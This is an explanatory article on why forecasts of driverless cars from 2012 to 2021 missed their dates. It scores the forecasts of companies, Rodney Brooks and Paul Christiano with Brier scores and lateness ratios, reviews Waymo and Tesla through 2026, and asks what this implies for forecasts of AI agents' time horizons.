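# Failed forecasts of self-driving cars and what they imply for AI timelines

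## What counts as a self-driving car, and what counts as a forecast

A self-driving car is a car that software drives for part or all of a trip. Between 2012 and 2019, carmakers, technology firms and analysts said that cars with no human driver would soon be common, and most of the dates they gave fell between 2018 and 2021. That did not happen by 2021. Driverless taxis arrived later, in fewer places and in a narrower form than predicted. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) counted five American cities where Waymo, an offshoot of Google and the leading US service, was running them at the end of 2025.

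Companies and researchers are publishing dates by which AI systems will do long stretches of professional work on their own, and sceptics respond by citing the failed forecasts of self-driving cars. Whether that is a good response depends on what people forecast about cars and what then happened. Both are harder to establish than they look, because speakers have used "self-driving" for several different things, and "prediction" almost as loosely.

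### Three cars

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5. The levels differ in whether the human or the system steers and controls speed, watches the road and reacts to it, and gets the car to safety when something fails.

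Level 2 automation is, in plain terms, driver assistance. On a motorway, for example, the software keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front. The driver has to watch the road the whole time, because the software can't recognise everything on it, and has to step in when it errs. A driver who stops paying attention is negligent but is still the driver. At level 1, the software handles either steering or speed, but not both.

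An example of level 4 is a robotaxi, a driverless car that people hire by the ride, working in one part of one city. The software does all of the driving and also handles faults. If a computing module fails, a backup takes over and brings the car to a safe stop, so the passengers can sleep. Level 3 is an awkward arrangement between this car and the previous one. The software does all the driving, but a person must stay ready to take over when prompted.

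SAE International's highest level, level 5, requires a car to drive on every road and in every condition in which a typically skilled human could reasonably drive, so a level 5 car may still pull over in a white-out or a flood. Brooks notes that nobody claims to have built one.

A robotaxi, unlike a car that can drive itself anywhere, is limited to an operating area, which is the set of streets, weather, speeds and hours in which it has approval to drive without a driver. SAE International's related term, "operational design domain", means the conditions for which the maker designed the system. You learn very little from a system's level unless you also know its operating area. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been level 4 for decades, so a company that promised "level 4 by 2021" could have kept its promise with a shuttle on a fenced loop. A level 3 system that handles mixed traffic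 and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build, which is one reason SAE International warns that the levels are labels and not a ranking.

A car's maker assigns its SAE level based on what the finished product is meant to do. SAE International says that no set of tests could verify the level. A prototype designed for level 4 therefore counts as level 4 even while an employee sits at the wheel, ready to take over.

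SAE International advises against the term "self-driving". Some people use it when no driver is present, others when nobody in the car is doing the driving, and others when software does any part of the driving. The motorway car meets the loosest of these definitions. Popular usage can also be too strict. An article in The Conversation described only the highest of the six levels, level 5, as truly driverless, which would exclude a taxi that crosses San Francisco with an empty front seat. The more useful definition, which also fits most of the old promises, is a car that carries passengers or goods with nobody in or beside it ready to take the controls.

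### The people who help

Even a car with nobody at the wheel has people around it, and two kinds of helper matter for judging forecasts.

A safety monitor is an employee who rides along to stop the car or take over if necessary. When Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025, its monitors sat in the front passenger seat. A service with a monitor in the car is supervised, whatever level of automation the maker claims for its software.

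Remote assistance is help that staff elsewhere give a driverless car when it cannot decide what to do. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on. In another, the car meets unannounced roadworks and the assistant draws a path around them. The software still steers and brakes in both cases. If a remote person steers and brakes instead, SAE International calls it remote driving and does not count it as automation.

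Companies publish no figure for how often their robotaxis call for human help, but a power cut on 20 December 2025 gave some evidence. It put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests piled up, answers came late, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Brooks, who lives in the city and took two dozen Waymo rides that year, infers that the company had too few people on duty. He also repeats a belief that the cars call for help every few miles, but he gives no source for it.

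Brooks concludes that taxis with remote assistance fall somewhat short of level 4. He is mistaken under SAE International's standard, which uses level 4 cars to illustrate remote assistance. A car would lose the label only if it depended on a remote person to take over the driving when something went wrong. But his conclusion fits better with what people expected. When he wrote his first predictions, in January 2018, "self-driving" meant a car that went where its owner sent it with no further human input, and taxis with remote assistance fall short of that.

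### Three statements that all pass for predictions

Suppose that in January 2017 three people make statements about driverless taxis in an invented city, Port Ellery. The head of a car company says, "We will launch driverless taxis in Port Ellery in 2020." A professor, asked by a newspaper, says that Port Ellery will have driverless taxis by 2020. A forecaster writes, "There is a 70% chance that by 31 December 2020 some company will be carrying paying members of the public on Port Ellery's streets with nobody in the car except passengers." The first such ride takes place in August 2022.

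All three look wrong. How wrong were they?

The company head announced a launch target, which is something the company wants and is perhaps working towards. A sensible manager might set a target with a one-in-four chance of being met, to motivate the engineers. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook from OTexts, defines a forecast as the most accurate statement about the future that the available information allows, whereas goals "are what you would like to have happen". The company missed its target, but that doesn't show what its head believed in 2017, so it can't show whether the belief was a bad one.

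The professor was presumably stating a belief, but she did not say how confident she was. If "by 2020" meant the year by which she thought a driverless taxi was as likely as not, a ride in 2022 is an ordinary outcome. If she was nearly certain of it by then, she made a serious mistake. Measuring how late the event came is worthwhile across many such dates, but the delay alone does not show how overconfident she was. She also did not define a driverless taxi. Had a supervised service opened in 2019, she could have claimed a success and her critics a failure, and nobody could have settled the dispute.

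Brooks's own predictions are a more careful version of the professor's. He lists each event in a table, dates it "no earlier than" a given year, and doesn't change the wording afterwards. This defines the events fairly well, but he still gives no probabilities.

The forecaster gave a defined event, a defined date and a number, and that is enough for a score. The usual one goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau and to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For yes-or-no events the Brier score is

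Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the sum runs over N forecasts. Lower is better. The Port Ellery forecaster gets (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A rival who had said 20% gets 0.04, and anyone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, "rain" and "no rain" alike, so it runs from 0 to 2, and its values for yes-or-no events are twice these.)

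The score is useful because a forecaster can expect her best result only by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is p but announces q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The second term is the uncertainty in the event, which she can't change. The first is zero only when q equals p. Brier remarked that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster, who varied his probabilities from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19 on Brier's doubled scale, while repeating 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

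A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events that deserve a 20% chance still happen one time in five. A forecaster who gives ten events a 70% chance each, and sees seven of them happen, has an average Brier score of 0.21, and her three misses don't show that she forecast badly. Judging forecasters this way therefore requires a series of forecasts, written down before the outcomes, about events defined clearly enough that even opponents would agree on whether they happened.

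### One taxi service, several verdicts

Forecasts of self-driving cars most often fail to meet that last condition, naming the event beforehand. The same Waymo service in San Francisco can fulfill one forecast and not another, depending on the event each forecast named.

| Event named | Had it happened by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|
| Passengers can hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel within a limited part of a major US city | Yes |
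| The same, with no human help from a distance | No |
| Such taxis run in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No; Waymo was in five cities |
| A private car takes its owner anywhere, with no driver | No |

Brooks ran into this problem with his own list of predictions. In 2018 he predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come to a major American city no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that looked and felt like that in San Francisco, eight years ahead of his date. His prediction was far too pessimistic if the test is what a passenger sees, but it still stands if "driverless" rules out remote staff. A year earlier he had applied the stricter definition to an easier event, a taxi service with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. He refused to count Cruise, General Motors' now defunct service, because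 it had admitted that people intervened a few per cent of the time, and he assumed the same of Waymo. He has since added a verdict for cases like these, which he calls "hemming and hawing".

Even the first row is open to some dispute. Brooks complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his own door, which matters if the event specifies "arbitrary" locations. The old forecasts can still be judged, but the judge has to define the event first, from the words the forecaster used at the time, and apply it to everyone alike. Otherwise it is easy to fault an optimist because family cars can't yet drive themselves everywhere, while excusing a pessimist because driverless cars still get help from remote staff.

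### AI agents and time horizons

Forecasts about AI agents will have a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps, without a person approving each step. Developers build one by connecting a general-purpose model to memory, a web browser and a computer interface, using code that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaffolding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent makes plans towards a goal, adapts when the outcome of a step is uncertain, and acts on its surroundings by creating files, doing things on the web or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. People can dispute whether a system has "little or no" oversight about as easily as they could dispute whether a car was "driverless".

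People most often measure such agents by their time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has more than one hundred tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on each task six times, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

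A two-hour horizon means that the model can replace two hours of sequential human labour half the time (METR, 2026). People misread it as the time the agent works alone, but agents usually finish much faster than people do. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, though people misread the horizon as a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the job, whose pace is closer to a freelancer's on the first day than to that of someone who knows the project.

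A time horizon measures a model that already exists. Someone who extends the trend to a later year is making a forecast and can be asked, like the professor in Port Ellery, which event they predict, by when, and how sure they are.

Bengio and colleagues exclude self-driving cars from their subject because the cars are "narrow systems", which do one job, while the models behind AI agents can do a wide range of jobs. That difference could make the cars a poor guide to AI agents. But both kinds of forecast are about software that must go from working most of the time with a person watching to working unsupervised, and the people who set the dates for cars misjudged how long that takes. Should the record on driverless cars affect the dates now given for AI agents, and if so, by how much should it change them?

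## What companies promised for 2018 to 2021, and what happened

Executives made most of the promises in interviews, on stage or on calls with investors. Few of them said exactly what a self-driving car would have to do. Through 2017, carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms were predicting that such cars would be available no later than 2022, according to a Los Angeles Times column, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). About two thirds of the rows below come from a history of automated vehicles that Quartz published in 2019.

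The outcomes use the definition of a driverless car given earlier, which allows for staff who help from a distance.

| Who | Said in | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in driverless cars | 2017 | Late: selected riders near Phoenix in 2019, the public in 2020 |
| Morgan Stanley, a bank | 2013–14 | Cars with "complete autonomous capability", then the whole market | 2018; 2026 | Neither happened |
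| Chris Urmson, Google | 2015 | His son, then 11, will not need a driving licence | Late 2019 | Missed |
| Tesla | 2015 | Full autonomy | 2018 | Missed; first taxis without staff on board in January 2026 |
| Baidu | 2015 | Self-driving cars in commercial use, then in mass production | 2018; 2020 | Late: driverless taxis in two Chinese cities in 2022 |
| Ford | 2016 | A level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Never launched |
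| Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Missed; Lyft moved the date to 2029 |
| Carlos Ghosn, Renault-Nissan | 2016 | Autonomous city driving, then a driverless car | 2020; 2025 | Neither carmaker launched one |
| Volvo | 2016 | A self-driving model | 2021 | Missed |
| Tesla | 2016 | A "hands-free" drive from New York to Los Angeles | End of 2017 | Missed |
| General Motors (GM) | 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Late: San Francisco in 2022, since closed |
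| Waymo | 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day | Within a few years | About 4,000 cars of all makes and 71,000 trips a day in late 2026 |
| Tesla | 2019 | A million robotaxis | 2020 | None that year |

### Tesla

Three of these rows are promises by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. In 2015 he promised full autonomy within three years, but "full autonomy" could describe several different kinds of car. His 2016 promise that a Tesla would drive itself across the country by the end of 2017 was much easier to check. One car had to make one trip, and Tesla could choose the route and weather and try as often as it liked. That is far less than a product would have to do, but Tesla still missed the deadline, and the trip had not happened when Quartz wrote about it in 2019.

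In April 2019 Musk made a far bigger promise, that Tesla would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020 and that they would cost riders much less than Uber or Lyft. The number was less absurd than it now sounds, because much of the fleet would have been cars that customers already owned. Brooks recalls that many buyers had paid extra for software on the understanding that their cars would soon be able to work as taxis, and Quartz reports Musk's figure for what an owner might earn, as much as $30,000 a year. So the forecast depended almost entirely on when the software would be ready, and Musk was wrong about that by years.

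Brooks (2020) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that he and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in AI companies, had agreed to eat all the Tesla robotaxis on the road at the end of 2020. Tesla had none on the road then. It opened its taxi service in June 2025 with an employee in the front of each car, and gave the first rides without one in January 2026.

### Ford, GM and Lyft

Ford's promise was fairly careful, since it specified the level of automation and limited the car to an operating area. Mark Fields, then its chief executive, told CNBC that by 2021 Ford would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals, whose passengers would never need to take over "in a predefined area". (Quartz lists this under 2015, but Ford made the announcement in August 2016.) Even so, in 2019 his successor, Jim Hackett, admitted that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles" and said that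 the first version, still due in 2021, would be significantly constrained. Ford later gave up on the project, mainly because the profits looked too distant.

GM told investors in late 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019. In the summer of 2019 its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch to do more testing and gave no new date. Cruise launched a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022. In the autumn of 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, whom a human driver had just hit, for tens of feet. Cruise took its cars off the streets after its handling of the accident (Fortune, 2024), and GM closed the business in December 2024. GM is the only long-established carmaker in the table that did roughly what it had promised, and its service ran for less than two years.

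In 2016, John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars by 2021 and that private car ownership would begin to disappear from major American cities by 2022. When Lyft went public in 2019, it gave 2029 in its filing as the goal for the majority of rides, which was ten years away rather than the five Zimmer had predicted in 2016.

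Some people in the industry were more cautious. Travis Kalanick, then head of Uber, called the driverless car "a multi-decade transition" in 2014 and told his drivers he would see them in 2035. In 2017 Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to level 5. His remark is often contrasted with the optimists' promises, but Ford had promised level 4 in a limited area, which Pratt's remark didn't cover.

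### Google, Waymo and Baidu

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. When California's governor signed a law on driverless cars in September 2012, Google co-founder Brin told reporters that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. In a 2015 talk, Urmson, who led the project, said that his elder son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure he didn't need one. Urmson's commitment was a goal rather than a forecast, as the forecasting textbook mentioned earlier uses those terms.

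The service that existed by the end of 2019 was small and ran in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Waymo had started charging for rides in Arizona in 2018, with safety drivers on board, and during 2019 it removed the drivers for a few hundred pre-approved passengers. By the end of the year the service had about 1,500 users a month. Waymo forbade them to talk about anything that went wrong, and the cars did not run in the rain. It opened the driverless service to the general public there in October 2020. Urmson's son would have been old enough to drive by then, but Waymo did not offer accounts to teenagers until the summer of 2025, again in Phoenix (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, 2026).

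In 2018 Waymo, by then a separate company, announced that it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars and said a fleet of that size could make about a million trips on a typical day. It also made a deal with Fiat Chrysler for up to 62,000 minivans. These statements are better read as options and capacities than as forecasts, but they show the scale Waymo was planning for. In May 2025, according to Brooks, it had 1,500 Jaguars on the road, had stopped taking deliveries from Jaguar and was building 2,000 more with a supplier in Arizona. That would make about 3,500 of the possible 20,000.

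Baidu, the Chinese search company, said in late 2015 that it wanted self-driving cars in commercial use within three years and in mass production within five. In August 2022, it began charging for rides in cars with no staff inside, in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing.

### Brooks's table of executive predictions

For years Brooks has shown audiences a slide listing 20 predictions by executives and others, with the year each was made and the year it was due. He copied them from a web page as it stood on 27 March 2017, near the height of the excitement about self-driving cars. In one, the chairman of Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025. In November 2019 a later chairman announced a "reality check" because making the cars safe had proved harder than the company had thought.

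By Brooks's count on 1 January 2026, the target dates for 18 of the 20 forecasts had passed. None of those 18 had come true, on time or late.

All 18 forecasts failed, but this is weaker evidence than 18 independent errors would be. The forecasters were watching the same demonstrations and one another's announcements, so if one was wrong about how soon the software would be good enough, most of the others were bound to be wrong too. The list also includes only people who were willing to name a date, so executives who thought the whole thing hopeless or said nothing were unlikely to appear on it. It is good evidence that the industry's public dates were far too early, and weaker evidence about what engineers in general believed.

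Part of Brooks's claim again depends on his definitions, but it is hard to dispute under any definition that the companies missed their deadlines. Until late 2020, the only service in the table that carried passengers with nobody at the wheel was Waymo's near Phoenix, which was open only to people the company had chosen. A carmaker that promised its own driverless car by 2020 or 2021 and never launched one failed by even a generous standard.

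Whether any of the predictions has come true since is a different matter. It depends on whether a driverless taxi may have remote helpers, and for Brooks it may not. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times quoted him as saying "there are no self driving cars deployed", when Waymo had been carrying the public without drivers for more than three years. On his reading, Cruise's service in San Francisco did not fulfil GM's promise even belatedly. On SAE International's, the promise came true about three years late. (GM made it after Brooks's snapshot, but the same choice arises for any prediction on the slide that named a kind of service and not a particular car.)

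In 2016, Ghosn expected an autonomous car for city conditions in 2020 and "probably 2025 for the driverless car". Whether he was right depends on whose cars he meant. If he meant cars from any company, he was right, and driverless cars arrived years before 2025. If he meant a car from Renault or Nissan, he was wrong. The quotation in Quartz fits either reading.

Brooks also refused to count the Chandler service at the start of 2020, objecting that Chandler wasn't a major city, that the riders were hand-picked, that the cars didn't run in the rain and that a remote safety driver monitored every ride. Some of these objections concern the technology and others the size of the service, so they aren't equally relevant to whether software could drive. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) relaxes the rule for one of his own forecasts, about driverless taxis in 50 large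 American cities, though he still expects to be right. For that forecast, he now accepts cars with remote helpers, but not cars with an employee in either front seat or following behind.

### The lateness ratio

Where an event did eventually happen, it's possible to say how late it was in proportion to the time the forecaster had allowed. The lateness ratio is

lateness ratio = (date it happened − date of the forecast) ÷ (date promised − date of the forecast)

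A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as forecast. The ratio makes long and short forecasts comparable. If an event happens two years late, the ratio is 1.2 for a ten-year forecast and 3 for a one-year forecast.

Four of the promises in the table have outcomes close enough to what was promised to be worth measuring. For each one, the event used is the most generous that fits the promise's wording, so the ratios are on the low side.

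| Promise | Event taken as the outcome | Years allowed | Years taken | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public near Phoenix, October 2020 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Baidu, late 2015 | Driverless taxis charge fares in Wuhan and Chongqing, August 2022 | 3 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| GM, late 2017 | Cruise starts commercial service in San Francisco, 2022 | 2.1 | 4.1 to 5.1 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
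| Tesla, 2015 | Taxi rides in Austin with no employee on board, January 2026 | 3 | 10 to 11 | 3.4 to 3.7 |

Some ratios are ranges because some dates are known only to the year. The ratios also depend on which event counts as fulfilling the forecast. If the approved riders of 2019 count as "ordinary people", Brin's ratio falls to 1.4. If Tesla's "full autonomy" meant a car that takes its owner anywhere, that has not happened, so there is no final ratio.

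When a predicted event hasn't happened yet, today's date gives a minimum for the forecast's lateness ratio. Lyft's promise that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides has already taken twice as long as Zimmer allowed, and its ratio would reach 2.6 if the company met its revised date of 2029. Musk expected a million robotaxis within about 20 months, and that forecast's ratio is 4.5 and rising. Ford's forecast will probably never have a final ratio. The main problem with averaging these ratios is that the worst forecasts drop out because the events they predicted never happened, so the average makes forecasters look more accurate than they were.

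It's also unclear whether delays grow in proportion to the time allowed. Google, Baidu and GM allowed themselves five, three and two years respectively, and each was two to four years late. A flat delay of about three years would fit those cases as well as a multiplier of about two. But for a new forecast that promises an event in one year, doubling would put it two years away and a flat delay would put it four years away. Four cases, all about the same technology in the same decade, aren't enough to show which rule is better.

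### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo came closest to what Google's people had promised, and its weekly paid rides grew tenfold in under two years. It provided about 50,000 a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 in six metropolitan areas in February 2026, when it announced that it had raised $16 billion (Waymo, 2026). By late March it was providing 500,000 a week in about ten cities, according to *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh, 2026).

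Counts of Waymo's cities differ, even within the same week. On 1 September, when Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas but named 14. The next day, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14. In late October, Waymo itself gave the number as 15, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*.

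The number of cities doesn't mean much, because the size of the service varies so much between them. Bloomberg estimates, cited by Herger, put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, across at least 860 square kilometres, and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Houston and Orlando have upwards of 50 cars each, and Denver and San Antonio have dozens. More than half of the fleet is in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

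In 2018, Waymo talked of a fleet that could make a million trips a day. Eight years later, it provides half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is roughly 7% of that figure.

Waymo also looks likely to miss a nearer goal. When it was in five cities, Tekedra Mawakana, one of its two chief executives, said that "you should expect us to be offering one million trips per week" by the end of 2026 (Technology Magazine, *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*). Reports in early December still put the figure at more than 500,000, which is a minimum, so the real number could be a good deal higher. But California's regulator publishes ride counts, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives 1,528,823 for September, Waymo's busiest month in the state, or about 357,000 a week. If its cars elsewhere were as busy,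 Bloomberg's fleet estimates would imply a national total of around 600,000 a week. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California are without a passenger.

Waymo's whole fleet numbered more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 and about 4,000 in October 2026. People familiar with the company's plans told Semafor that it expected 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026). To reach 8,000, Waymo would have had to double its fleet in about ten weeks. The 20,000 expected for 2027 matches the number of Jaguars that Waymo said in 2018 it might buy.

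Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The area they operate in hasn't always grown with the miles. Brooks notes that Waymo pulled back from driving on freeways on 19 May 2026, after a number of safety incidents. Brooks also notes that its cars were caught in hours-long traffic jams across the north of San Francisco on 4 July, when crowds came to see the fireworks.

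### Tesla in late 2026

Musk has kept setting dates. In May 2025, a month before the Austin launch, he said he expected "hundreds of thousands, if not over a million" fully autonomous Teslas on American roads by the end of 2026, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk Vows Hundreds of Thousands of Self-Driving Teslas by 2026* (2025). In July he told investors that the taxi service would probably reach about half the US population by the end of 2025. In October he said the Austin area alone would have 500 or more cars by then. By November, Brooks says, Musk was talking about doubling a fleet that had started at 30.

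In June 2026 Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet was 59 vehicles in three Texas cities, according to the Los Angeles Times, *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk’s self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026). Tesla had not disclosed the figure until new rules made it public. Waymo had more than 600 vehicles registered in Texas. A reporter who tried Tesla's service in Austin found a safety monitor in the front seat on three of ten rides. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla sells rides through the same app, every car had a human driver. A Tesla lawyer had told California regulators that the software there was not designed to work without one.

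Musk blamed regulators for the slow start. But Texas had few rules for Tesla to meet, and Tesla had yet to launch in Arizona and Nevada, where it had obtained test permits the year before. In April, Musk said the cars were getting "paranoid" and stuck, for instance at railway crossings and broken traffic lights.

The second half of 2026 went much better for Tesla. Freedom Bunker's *‘SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed’* (2026) carries notes by Gene Munster, an investor who owns Tesla shares, on the figures Tesla presented at its shareholder meeting on 3 December. They show driverless service in eight cities, up from six in late October. Texas had more than 1,000 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat taxis without steering wheels or pedals, compared with just over 300 in Austin in October. Driverless miles had risen from 2 million at the end of September to over 10 million.

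These numbers come from Tesla through a friendly investor, and a Cybercab in the fleet may not carry passengers every day. If they are right, Tesla was driving a little under a million driverless miles a week that autumn, about a quarter of Waymo's pace. A forecast based on the 59 cars in June would have been far too low by December. But the 1,000 Cybercabs are about a thousandth of the million robotaxis that Musk had promised for 2020.

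At the same meeting, Musk said he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is “99% Confident” Tesla’s Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). He added that when people could use it would depend on regulators (dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung, 2026, *Musk*). He was more cautious when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, saying the company had to be careful about expanding. The cars still run only within set areas.

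Unlike the promises of 2015 to 2019, this one comes with a probability, so it can have a Brier score. Musk gets 0.0001 if he is right and 0.98 if he is wrong, close to the worst possible score of 1. Before anyone can score the forecast, somebody has to decide what counts as working everywhere. Tesla could say that its software was able to drive in Lagos or Mumbai and lacked only the permits, and without permits nobody could test that claim by running the cars there with no one inside.

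## How forecasters with nothing to sell did

The missed promises show how companies announce products, but only indirectly how accurately informed people could forecast. Better evidence comes from people who had no driverless car to promote and gave a date or a probability. Some of their forecasts were also too early, and a few were much too late.

### Paul Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, began betting that self-driving taxis would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He offered even odds and made about a dozen bets, because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the chance at 60%. He had spent only ten to twenty hours on the subject, and reasoned mainly that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident that today's obstacles will last. He lowered his estimate to between 50% and 60% in mid-2017,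 and to less than 50% by 2018.

He conceded in July 2023. He wrote that the first service that might have met his terms was the one in Phoenix in 2022. A reader counted eight Cruise cities, but only by including places where Cruise had just announced a service or was only hiring. Even in San Francisco, Cruise had a waiting list and let many users ride only between 10pm and 5am, in half of the city.

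Since the event didn't happen in time, the Brier score is the square of the stated probability. Christiano's 60% scores 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50%. He later thought 30% to 40% would have been right given the evidence he had in 2016. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09, and one of 10% scores 0.01.

Christiano, who lost the bet, nevertheless thinks that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The arithmetic supports him if his revised estimate is correct. Suppose the right probability was 35%, the middle of his range. The avoidable part of a forecaster's expected score is the squared distance between the forecast and 35%, which is 0.0625 for both 10% and 60%. The 10% forecaster scored far better because the event didn't happen, which had a 65% chance under this assumption. Nobody can check from a single event whether 35% was right. The dozen bets don't help,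 since they all depended on the same ten cities and so amount to one forecast.

Almost everyone told Christiano that 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. That same year, Ford and Lyft were promising driverless cars by 2021. If those three were typical, many engineers didn't believe the dates that companies were giving the public. But three people is a very small sample, and Christiano was recalling their views seven years later. The event they were judging was also demanding, so an engineer could have expected a driverless taxi in one city by 2020 and still thought ten cities by 2023 was absurd.

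### When the ten cities came

Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on 24 February 2026. According to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026), that brought it to ten metropolitan areas. TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) lists the other six as Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin.

Nine of these areas contain one of the country's 50 largest cities. Orlando's doesn't, because only a little over 300,000 people live within the city limits. Nashville is among the 50, and Waymo announced its opening there on 7 April. (If San Jose is counted separately from San Francisco, the total reached ten in February.) At first, Waymo admitted riders in the newest cities by invitation. On 22 April, 9to5Google (2026) listed five cities where the service was fully available in Waymo's own app, and two more where passengers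 could get one of its cars through Uber. By 8 July, Waymo claimed in *From the road* (2026) that anyone could download an app and ride in more than ten cities.

Christiano allowed seven and a quarter years from April 2016, and the event took between 9.9 and 10.3, so the lateness ratio is about 1.4 on any of the readings. This slightly understates his error, because he gave the event a 60% chance by July 2023, so his 50% date must have been earlier. If that date was the middle of 2022, the ratio is 1.6.

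He did much better the second time. In July 2023, a reader asked whether he would still bet at even odds on a deadline of July 2028. He said yes, and gave a median of about two and a half years, or January 2026, for ten of the 50 largest cities to have self-driving cars that the public could hail. That happened in April 2026 if invitation-only service counts, and by early July if it doesn't, so the wait was 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as his median forecast.

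He had changed the figure from two years to two and a half within a minute of posting it, and told readers to take that as a sign of how unstable it was. Forecasting was also easier than in 2016, since by 2023 driverless taxis were already working in Phoenix and the remaining task was largely to open in more places. Still, his estimate held even though Cruise, then the company with the most cities on its list, stopped running three months later. He gave a longer estimate of three and a half years, or January 2027, for a stricter event, a service that could cover more than half of the commutes in each city.

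### Rodney Brooks's dates

Brooks had no driverless cars to sell, though he is not quite a disinterested party. According to the Los Angeles Times, he co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and a company that makes robots for warehouses and factories. In January 2018 he predicted dates for several events, and those predictions can now be checked.

One of Brooks's forecasts is almost the same as Christiano's. He predicted that driverless taxis would operate in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025, using cars that people would drive themselves at other times. He now thinks this is unlikely to happen before 2050. Driverless taxis that don't meet that last condition were operating in ten major cities 14 months after his earliest date.

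Brooks's next prediction was that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo has expanded faster than he thought it would, reaching 15 by late October 2026 when he had expected ten that year. But he will be wrong only if driverless taxis reach about 35 more by the end of 2027, and Waymo said in February 2026 that it was laying the groundwork for a total of 20 or more.

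The prediction he got wrong, if taxis with remote helpers count, was that no major city would have a driverless taxi with free choice of stops before 2032. San Francisco seemed to have one by the start of 2025. He had allowed at least 14 years and it took at most seven, so the lateness ratio is 0.5 or less. GM and Baidu took about twice as long as they had said they would, so his error was proportionally as big as theirs, in the opposite direction.

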